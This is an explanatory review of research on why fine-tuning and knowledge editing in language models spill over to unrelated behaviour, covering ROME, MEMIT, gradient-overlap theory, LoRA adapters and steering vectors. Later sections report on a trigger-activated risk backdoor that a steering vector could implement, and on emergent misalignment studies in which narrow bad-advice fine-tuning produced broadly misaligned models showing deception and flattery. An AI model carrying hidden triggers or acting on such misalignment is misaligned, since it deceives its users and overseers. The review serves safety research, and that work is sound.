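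Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to move one answer around a ring, with facts from a second ring as the ones to preserve. Moving the answer by one place lowered recall on the second ring by about 2 percentage points. Moving it by two places lowered recall by 67 points, and moving it by three or four places lowered it by about 75. A two-place move distorted the distances between the entities' vectors about twelve times as much as a one-place move. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average, and the distortion accounted for 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy among these edits.

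This partly fits the memory view. Moving an answer further around the ring probably requires a larger change in the value, so the error and the write should both be larger. But protection hardly helped, since recall fell about as much on the ring that ROME was meant to preserve as on a third ring that played no part in the edit. This may be because the model is so small and stores so many facts that it has few unused directions to write in.

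The effect also appears in a larger model, in a milder form. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. The further the false answers were from the true months, the more the ring of months in the model's representations broke up, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. They attribute the damage to entangled storage, in which unrelated facts share the same directions. This fits a memory with crosstalk much better than a table of separate entries.

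### Does it matter where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best in the same middle layers to which they had traced facts, and took this as evidence that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the connection fact by fact, with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If an edit overwrites a stored fact, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places in layer 6. Instead, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

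Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer they tested except the last, including layers far from where tracing had placed the fact. In other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than about an additional 3 percent of the variation.

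The memory view can plausibly explain part of this. Because the layers' outputs add up, a change in one layer can cancel a fact that other layers supply. An edit needs a key that identifies the subject and later layers that respond to the new value, but the old fact does not need to be in the matrix being edited. Meng and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, and Hase and colleagues suggest something similar to explain their result.

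Another reply is that an average success score of 99 percent at layer 6 leaves little variation for tracing to explain. This reply is less convincing, because Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for reworded questions and for neighbours, where the success of edits varies more.

If a write succeeds in almost any layer, as the finding suggests, its success in one layer is no evidence that earlier training stored the fact there, or that fine-tuning will. So someone forecasting what fine-tuning will do has no good reason to measure key overlap only in the layer that tracing picks out.

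More recent studies suggest that tracing can find the right region of a model but is unreliable for single layers. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and editing pointed to the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, as in ordinary language models, but the best layers for editing did not exactly match the traced ones. However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits.

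### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Much of the evidence above dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now small and old models. Newer editing methods can make many more edits before a model loses its general abilities. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, sequential MEMIT edits with a Wikipedia-based C destroyed general abilities within 100 to 1,000 edits. When C was computed from the model's own text instead, the models retained much of their ability after 10,000 edits.

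*CrispEdit* (2026) goes beyond protecting keys alone. It uses both halves of K-FAC, computed on data that represent the abilities to preserve, and the output half accounts for how much the final answers depend on each layer's output. The method allows changes that alter some internal outputs, as long as they barely affect the model's performance on those data. The paper treats AlphaEdit as a special case that is unnecessarily strict and rules out useful edits.

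Park and Jo found that edits to masked diffusion models work for single-token answers but deteriorate quickly as the answer grows longer. The model passes through half-finished answers that the search for the edit's value had not covered, and including them in the search restored much of the performance. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses ROME and MEMIT to study how Gemma-2-2B processes facts. It makes only one edit per copy of the model because its tool for reading the model's internal features degrades sharply as edits accumulate.

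Another option is to store a new fact in its own slot. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) wrote a new association into one spare feed-forward unit of a small model with the GPT-2 architecture, setting both the inputs that activate the unit and the output it adds. The target token rose from rank 578 to rank 1, and the model's loss on other text increased by 0.25%. A rank-one update increased that loss about 40 times as much just to bring the token into the top ten. This is probably because a unit with a nonlinearity can stay inactive when an input overlaps only slightly with its key, whereas a linear memory responds to every overlap.

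Many leading models now use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. The overlap between two inputs then also depends on the routing. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* that researchers developed nearly all editors like ROME and MEMIT on models without experts. Their paper extends the method by treating each expert as a separate memory and joining the experts' keys into one long key, with each part weighted by the router. Two inputs that share no experts then have zero overlap in that layer, however similar they were when they reached the router.

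## The view that overlapping gradients decide what else changes

A researcher who forecasts spillover from keys has to choose a layer, and the editing experiments give no good reason to prefer one over another. A rival view avoids this choice because it is based on how the model's output for an input would respond to a small change in each trained weight. If the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, training on one input will also change the output for the other.

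### From key overlap to gradient overlap

Let f(x) be one output of the model for the input x, such as the score of a particular answer. Its gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one number for each trained weight, which gives the rate at which the output rises as that weight increases. To reduce an error e at a training input x, a gradient step moves the weights by ηe∇f(x). The output for another input x′ then changes by approximately

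ηe × ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The inner product is the gradient overlap of the two inputs. Theorists call this function of two inputs the neural tangent kernel.

For a single matrix W, the score of an answer with output vector u is u·Wk, and its gradient with respect to W is the outer product ukᵀ. If the other input has the key q and we look at an answer with output vector u′, the gradient overlap is

(u·u′)(k·q)

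The gradient overlap is the overlap of the output vectors times the overlap of the keys. Both factors already appeared in the formula for the softmax write. If we track the same answer at every input, the overlap of the output vectors is constant, so key overlap and gradient overlap give the same ranking of which inputs will change most.

In a deep network, every weight matrix contributes a term of this form, with u replaced by g, the gradient of the network's final output with respect to that matrix's output. The total is the sum of (g·g′)(k·k′) over all matrices and, for text, over all pairs of token positions. A forecast based only on keys omits the factor g·g′, which can be negative or zero.

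Two inputs can have orthogonal gradients even when their keys overlap. In the earlier examples, training the single-matrix memory on (0.6, 0.8) nearly erased its output for (1, 0). The same inputs overlap just as much as first-layer keys in a network with two hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative. The first unit has the weights (1, −1), the second has (−1, 2), and the network adds up their outputs. The old input, (1, 0), activates only the first unit, the new input activates only the second, and both produce an output of 1. A small training step on the new input changes only weights that the old input does not use, so the old output stays at exactly 1.

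### One training step in a language model

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what one small step on a training example does to the model's predictions elsewhere:

change in log-probabilities ≈ η × A × K × error

The error is the one-hot target minus the predicted probabilities at the training example. K is a table of gradient overlaps, with one entry for each pair of possible answers, that converts the error into changes in scores at the other input. A then subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each score's change, because raising every score equally does not change the probabilities.

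Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network processes the two digits similarly. In text, each token of an answer depends on the tokens before it, so the relevant overlap is between whole combinations of prompt and answer.

To test this, they fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of answers they had not trained on. Rephrased versions of the trained answer first became slightly more likely and then less likely. Versions with the words in random order became less likely from the start. This fits the formula if rephrasings have a large gradient overlap with the trained answer and scrambled text has almost none. The overlap raises the probability of similar answers while the error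 is large, but probabilities must sum to one, so the growing probability of the trained answer eventually lowers theirs.

During fine-tuning, the model kept becoming more likely to respond to a question with the correct answer to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason fine-tuned models hallucinate. It also fits the direction prediction, since the spillover goes toward trained answers. However, in these comparisons they inferred the size of the overlap from the kind of text instead of measuring it.

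*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports gradient measurements from an experiment that sorted questions by whether a language model could already answer them, then trained the model on the ones it got wrong. Among the known questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the strongest opposition. These were gradients of the loss, so they also include the model's error on each question. When the loss gradients of two questions point in opposite directions, a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other.

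### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under some conditions, gradient overlap makes spillover unavoidable in models trained by gradient descent on squared error.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on m examples, each with a single output. The gradients at those examples span a subspace of all possible weight changes, called the fine-tuning tangent space. Each training step adds a combination of these gradients to the weights, so the weights can move only within this subspace as long as the gradients stay nearly constant.

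The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the smallest root-mean-square change that a weight change of length one in the tangent space can cause in the outputs the developer wants to leave alone. If γ is above zero, every direction available to fine-tuning changes some of those outputs.

The proof is short for a linear model f(x) = θ·x, where the gradient is x. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, r the vector of initial errors, and Δ the total change in θ.

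1. Gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to θ, so Δ lies in the tangent space.
2. Training ends when the errors are zero, which requires XΔ = r. If X stretches vectors by at most a factor of σ, the length of Δ must be at least ‖r‖/σ.
3. By the definition of γ, the mean squared change on the other inputs is at least γ²‖Δ‖².

With spillover measured as half the mean squared change, it follows that

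spillover ≥ ½ γ²‖r‖² / σ²

In the two-input memory, the bound is exact. The single training key has length one, so σ is 1. The error is −1.6 and γ is the key overlap, 0.6, so the bound is ½ × 0.36 × 2.56 = 0.46. The delta rule changed the old output by −0.96, and half the square of that change is also 0.46.

For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues proved a bound of the same form with a smaller constant. In these models, the gradients change as the weights move, so training can leave the original tangent space. They showed that the part of the weight change outside this space grows only with the square of the initial errors, so it cannot cancel the part inside if the errors are small enough. The theorem therefore guarantees more spillover from larger errors only while the errors are small enough to meet its conditions.

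The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction and more examples make more directions available. Suppose the two-input memory must also learn an output for the key (0, 1). The training keys now span the whole plane, including a direction that does not affect the old key's output, so γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The actual spillover depends on the second target. If (0, 1) should keep returning 0, W must become (−1.67, 0), and the old output falls from 1 to −1.67. If it should return −2, W becomes (1, −2), and the old output does not change. For a dataset with thousands of examples, the bound probably guarantees little, even if the spillover is large.

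### Distance and small updates are poor guides

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer. They trained each model on points from two populations, A and B, each close to its own six-dimensional subspace. They then changed the labels of 8 to 100 points from A, fine-tuned on those points alone, and measured how much the outputs for B changed.

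With 32 fine-tuning points, the mean squared change for B in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the two subspaces shared no directions to 0.1555 when they were identical. In the attention model it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Distance between inputs cannot explain these increases, because both populations are centred on zero and equally spread out. The average squared distance between a point in A and a point in B is therefore the same however many directions the subspaces share.

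In a second experiment, the two populations had the same centre, but B was more spread out. Spillover grew as the points in B moved further from the fine-tuning points. This result is less informative because, in a linear model, doubling an input doubles the effect of any weight change on its output.

Awasthi and colleagues also added a penalty that pulled the weights toward their pretrained values. The penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

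Experiments on language models provide related evidence. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models pretrained for different lengths of time. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Updates of the same size can therefore do different amounts of damage to different models. For a given model, though, larger changes did more harm, so keeping updates small does help.

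The experiments on small models do not show whether gradient overlap predicts what else changes better than key overlap does. In the linear model, the input, the key and the gradient are the same vector. They differ in the attention model, but Awasthi and colleagues did not compare the two measures there. They also used squared error instead of cross-entropy, and their largest model was tiny. They consider their theorem a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, but call for a more detailed study of real language models.

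### How far a linear forecast reaches in larger models

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested the underlying approximation in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They chose facts that each model already knew, then fine-tuned the model on other facts with LoRA. For each chosen fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor.

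Before the main runs, the researchers nudged the weights in a few directions taken from the gradients of the protected facts, repeated the training and recorded the margins. A linear model of these responses predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998 at the standard learning rate. Nudges in random directions had effects too small to measure. This supports the claim that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size.

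But all five of Su and Zhang's preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. One reason is that forgetting took much larger weight changes than those on which they had checked the linear model. In Qwen3-0.6B, losing a fact took a change about 18 times as large as the largest one they had checked.

Upper limits on the risk to each fact were more successful. One version assumed that a fact's sensitivity to the weights stays constant during training, and failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. It failed on 34 facts, and for each, the change in sensitivity was large enough to use up the fact's whole margin. A version that allowed for this change held in every condition but could guarantee the safety of fewer facts.

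Su and Zhang used plain gradient descent on small batches for these runs. With Adam, changes in the margins stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps. So even if gradient overlap correctly describes the first few steps, it may not predict the effects of a full training run.

### When fine-tuning changes the representations

The most serious objection to both views is that useful fine-tuning changes the model's internal representations. If it does, keys and gradients from before training no longer describe the model by the end. Theorists call training "lazy" when the gradients stay nearly constant and "rich" when the network learns new features.

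A model with two weights can show the difference. Let f(x) = vwx, where v and w are both trainable. The gradient with respect to v is wx, and the gradient with respect to w is vx, so the gradient overlap of two inputs is

(v² + w²)xx′

Suppose the model has to learn vw = 1. If v and w both start at 0.1, they both end at 1, and the overlap, v² + w², grows from 0.02 to 2, so an overlap measured before training would be too small by a factor of 100. If v starts at 10 and w at 0, w only has to rise to about 0.1, and the overlap barely changes.

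*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* supports the lazy description by showing that parameter-efficient fine-tuning with an explicit penalty on distance from the pretrained weights is equivalent to learning with a tangent kernel. Without such a penalty, whether the lazy description holds seems to depend on the model's history.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, solved a larger version of the two-weight model, in which every coefficient of a linear function is a product of two weights. Fine-tuning can reuse pretrained features with little change, learn a few new features regardless of pretraining, do neither, or do some of both, depending on the initial scale of the weights in each layer. They proved that no initialization can fully combine a preference for pretrained features with a preference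 for using only a few features, but smaller initial weights in the earlier layers give a useful compromise.

Anguita and colleagues found that the same change also helped an image classifier pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more. Fine-tuning compressed the final layer's representation but kept it aligned with the pretrained one. If their theory carries over to language models, a developer would need to know how the weights were scaled before pretraining to tell whether a forecast that assumes lazy training will work.

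### Why two matrices generalize where one does not

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which training produces transfer although fixed keys predict none. The task is a symbolic version of learning where people live and what language they speak. The 80 people are divided into 20 groups of four, and everyone in a group has the same city and language. The training data give everyone's city, but the language of only one person in each group.

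Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer attention model on these data. One used a single matrix to turn the attended tokens into answers, and the other used a product of two matrices. The two versions can represent the same functions, and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices gave the right language for the other 60 people.

With a single matrix, each person's key is orthogonal to everyone else's, so what the model learns about one resident of Paris doesn't affect its predictions about another. Training on a person's city leaves all the languages equally likely for that person, as the memory view predicts. With two matrices, the first gives each person a hidden vector that is the key for the second. Training gives people from the same city similar hidden vectors, so the language learned for one of them also applies to the others.

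Huang and colleagues traced the difference to the solutions gradient descent tends toward. Among the matrices that fit the data by a given margin, training a single matrix leads toward the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, while training a product of matrices leads toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be small for matrices of low rank.

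For two residents of Paris, we can write the scores as a small table:

| | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | ? |

The training data fix three entries at 1 and leave the fourth free. The Frobenius norm is smallest when the free entry is 0, meaning the model has learned nothing about the second resident's language. The nuclear norm is 2.24 when the free entry is 0 but 2 when it is 1, because the matrix then has rank one. So the version with two matrices fills in "French".

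The same mechanism can also create false connections. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. When cities were paired with their real languages, the correct language for a held-out person ranked between 0.00 and 0.13 on average among ten candidates, where 0 is best. Arbitrary links were harder to learn, but the models still picked up most of them. The average ranks were between 0.17 and 1.28 for links between a person's sport and favourite music, and between 0.19 and 4.55 for scrambled pairs of cities and languages. An average rank of 4.55 is no better than a random ordering.

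Products of trained matrices are common in practice. Attention blocks contain them, and a LoRA adapter is one. In the toy model, measuring keys or gradients before training would show no special connection between two residents of Paris, because training creates the connection. Forecasts that rely only on the initial model therefore miss it. This is less of a problem if the overlap can be measured again after some training.

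### How much the representations change in practice

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that a model's behaviour can change long before its representations do. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own output, but they could still interpret text that used them. That ability and the representations behind it decayed only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

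The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time for the representations was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, as expected if they drift because noise accumulates over many updates. Luo and colleagues could use a linear model on fixed features to account for the order in which the rules disappeared. They also saw the same separation in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

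These results suggest that a lazy forecast can work early in fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data only removed options and contained no new rules, so fitting it required few new features. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which extends kernel theories of forgetting from squared error to generated text, adds that training can leave behind structure that affects later training but not the current objective, so a test of behaviour alone would miss it.

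Experiments on new facts suggest that fine-tuning relies heavily on existing representations even when it can change every weight. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave arbitrary labels to facts that a model already knew. For example, they taught it that the emblem of Paris is a crab, without telling it that "crab" stood for Europe, and then asked for the emblem of Munich. They repeated this across 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning all the weights.

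Before fine-tuning, they also trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal vector for each subject. The classifier's accuracy predicted how well the new labels would generalize to other subjects, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier's answers also explained more of the model's wrong labels than the pretrained model's own answers did. To compare several explanations for these errors, they split the credit for each error equally among the explanations that fitted it. The classifier's top three answers for each subject received 21.5 percent of the credit, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled the wrong labels. The pretrained model's own top three answers received 11.5 percent.

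This evidence is correlational, and Mehri and Schütze did not measure gradient overlap. Rather than use plain key overlap, their classifier first rescales the vectors so that the directions in which they vary most do not dominate, much as ROME does with C⁻¹. Two subjects can therefore share a feature that fine-tuning will use even if the cosine between their vectors does not reveal it.

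## The view that fine-tuning moves the model along concepts it already has

Mehri and Schütze found that new labels spread along distinctions a model could already draw. This suggests that narrow training data may mostly push the model's activations along a direction that already represents a concept, such as risk or malice. The side effects would then depend much more on what else the model uses that concept for than on how closely other inputs resemble the training examples. Most of the evidence for this view comes from LoRA adapters, which are small enough to analyze piece by piece.

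### When an adapter is a steering vector

For an incoming key k, a rank-one adapter with row a and column b adds

b(a·k)

to the layer's output. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a larger adapter as a sum of such terms and calls this conditional steering, because the input determines how hard the adapter pushes in each direction.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a constant added to its output. A rank-one adapter acts like a steering vector if a·k is nearly the same for every input.

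Suppose medical questions have the key (3, 1, 0) and financial questions have the key (3, 0, 1). All keys share the first component, 3. One possible source of this shared component is the formatting tokens that appear in every conversation with a chat model. If an adapter has a = (1, 0, 0), its dot product with both keys is 3, so it changes the output equally for both kinds of question. If a = (0, 1, 0), the dot product is 1 for the medical key and 0 for the financial one, so the adapter behaves like a memory entry that only medical questions can retrieve.

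Training on medical questions alone moves a along the medical key, because the gradient for a is always a multiple of the incoming key. If a ends up at (3, 1, 0), its dot product is 10 with the medical key and 9 with the financial key. A key-value write can therefore act almost like a steering vector, so the memory view can explain adapters that affect everything. It is harder to explain what determines b.

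### Steering vectors that carry facts and attitudes

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases in which a fine-tuned model applies what it learned to a very different kind of question. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on four tasks:

- In the risk task, the model always chose the risky option (or always the safe one) in a range of scenarios, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.
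- In the location task, it learned distances and directions from a city with a codename such as "City 12345" to known cities, and then had to identify the city.
- In the function task, it learned the outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, and then had to describe the function.
- In the backdoor task, it chose riskily only if a trigger was present, and then had to report that it had a backdoor.

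They put a rank-64 adapter on the down-projection of a single layer and collected the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the first three tasks, the cosine between almost any two of these vectors was close to one in absolute value. A rank-one adapter would always give this result, because everything it adds is a multiple of b, but the rank-64 adapter in effect used only one direction when it could have added vectors in 64 independent directions.

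The cosines don't show that the push was equally strong everywhere, or even that it always had the same sign. A better test is to replace the adapter with a single vector. Wang and colleagues trained such a vector directly, and on the first three tasks the model answered the out-of-context questions at least as well with it as with the adapters. Vectors they extracted from trained adapters also worked on the function task, but less reliably.

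In the location and function tasks, however, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the codename. In an associative memory, the key determines where a vector applies, so these two tasks look like a memory with one entry, for which the researchers did the lookup by hand. The risk task is a cleaner case of steering, because they added the vector at the last token before the answer in every scenario. In that task, the directions they extracted from adapters often pointed toward recognizable words. For a model trained to choose safely, these included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

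If training finds a concept the model already has, the learned vector for "City 12345" should resemble the obvious candidate, the model's activation for the city's real name minus its activation for the codename. The researchers measured this in the function task, where the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious ones and were no closer to the vector for the right function than to those for other functions. Vectors from training runs that differed only in their random seed also had low cosine similarity with each other.

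A low cosine between two vectors is less damaging to this view than it seems, because the vectors can still have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for two models and five traits, that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour. Adding an orthogonal component to a steering vector often made no difference, presumably because much of what later layers receive doesn't affect their output. For the same reason, a steering vector that works is weak evidence about where or how the model represents the concept.

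A fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. In the backdoor task, adding the same vector at the last token every time gave nearly 100 percent accuracy on new examples of the same kind, although the task seems to need an adapter that can detect the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that the token picks up a signal of risk from the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original queries at that token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. The steered model did not show out-of-context knowledge, and did worse than the untrained model when asked about the backdoor. The LoRA adapters failed too, so this task cannot show whether such knowledge needs more than a steering vector.

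### How far a constant push goes

Constant shifts also appear in models that other researchers had fine-tuned for their own purposes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model responded to unrelated prompts with text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with advice about high-growth stocks.

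Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share something, a model can lower its loss on all of them by representing it all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, while loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them.

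Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the shift, and even one unrelated text for every ten training texts reduced it considerably. However, one of the three models then learned less of what it was supposed to learn. The reduced shift fits the memory view well. The constant push causes errors on unrelated text, so training has to separate the keys, as it did when it alternated between two pairs in the two-input memory. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. The steering account may therefore describe narrow fine-tuning much better than fine-tuning in general.

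Adapters trained on richer tasks look more like key-value entries, each with its own trigger, than like steering vectors. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put rank-one adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-32B and trained them on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapters gave 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. Their readings a·k varied from token to token. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. About 22 percent of the adapters responded to one clear pattern, roughly the same share as for the model's own feed-forward cells. Ward and colleagues also tried using the directions the adapters write as steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive.

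Teaching a model new content may also require more than adding a fixed vector to its activations. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares such steering vectors with LoRA adapters of the same size in models that generate images and video. The vectors reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning as well as the adapters did in three models, and better in a fourth. But when supervised fine-tuning taught a model to draw invented people, the vectors recovered only 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness, and the adapters recovered more. These results fit the idea that a steering vector can select from what a model already represents but adds little that is new.

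### One direction for misalignment

Emergent misalignment may be an example of fine-tuning moving a model along a concept it already has. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model judge the answers.

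A single rank-one adapter on the down-projection of layer 24 in a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was enough to cause the effect. Training it on the sports data made 9.5 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 16 percent for the medical data and 21.5 percent for the financial data. More than 99.5 percent of the answers were still coherent. The adapter can only add a multiple of one vector b, so it can't store separate bad answers about money, marriage and politics, and the variety must come from the rest of the model.

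Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this setup with the financial data and also got misaligned models. They could not confirm Turner and colleagues' finding that the adapter's vectors change direction abruptly when misalignment appears. At first, training a misaligned model on 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign it permanently. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, further training on bad advice could misalign the model again. Superficial features of the data can therefore have large effects, and the direction of b is not the only thing that matters.

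If fine-tuning on each of these datasets recruits the same concept, it should change models in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that it does, and that researchers can use this shared direction to control misaligned behaviour. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* finds that weight updates from different harmful datasets had relatively high cosine similarity, and that averaging the weights of two of the fine-tuned models produced a model that was still coherent and broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning.

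However, the datasets that gave the same direction were alike in form, since all of them consisted of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extended the comparison to insecure code, to a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, and to versions of the medical and aesthetic data rewritten as code. In the earlier work, most cosines between misalignment directions had been above 0.8. Li and colleagues found the following averages across layers:

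| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

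Low cosines alone could be misleading, for the reason already given, but Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the directions. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. When they removed its own misalignment direction from its activations, the rate fell to 1.30 percent. When they instead removed the insecure-code model's direction, the rate rose to 15.28 percent, although it should have fallen if the two models shared a direction.

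Fine-tuned models also misbehave in more varied ways than a single concept of misalignment would suggest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different rates of each kind. The evidence therefore supports a direction that similar datasets share, but not one universal direction for misalignment.

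### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues asked why a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice usually misbehaves on other subjects too, when it could learn the medical behaviour alone. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model answered medical questions badly about 60 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40 percent of the time. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not isolate the medical behaviour, because enough good advice to prevent general misalignment also reduced the rate of bad medical answers to less than 5 percent.

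The researchers trained a narrow model by penalizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between its predictions and the original model's on non-medical questions. It gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, and even a steering vector can implement it. They trained narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at the same layer, and compared them in three ways.

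They scaled each trained change up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow solution did at any size, and usually needed a smaller norm to do so.

They perturbed the trained weights x by replacing them with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise orthogonal to x. This rotates the solution in a random direction by an amount that depends on ε. At every noise level, the loss increased more for the narrow solution.

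**Further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

The first result may seem odd, because all the training questions were medical and a narrow solution should handle them just as well. The penalty may have made the narrow solutions worse at the medical task. But the third result suggests that this is at most part of the explanation, since training could reach a lower loss by moving from the narrow solution to general misalignment.

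Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules and no penalty, looking for a run that fit the data equally well but stayed better aligned. On their largest sets of questions, no run beat another by more than about 4 points out of 100 on alignment while also having a lower training loss. They note that all the runs may have reached the same solution, so the result shows that a better one is hard to find by accident but doesn't rule one out.

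For adapters, the memory view can explain part of the difference in norm. In the earlier example, the medical key is (3, 1, 0) and the financial key is (3, 0, 1). If the adapter's reading vector must have a dot product of 1 with the medical key, the shortest option is a = (0.3, 0.1, 0), which has length 0.32 and a dot product of 0.9 with the financial key. If its dot product with the financial key must also be 0, the shortest option is about (0.16, 0.53, −0.47), which has length 0.73. The narrow adapter, which responds only to medical questions, needs a reading vector 2.3 times as long because it has to cancel the effect of the large component that the two keys share.

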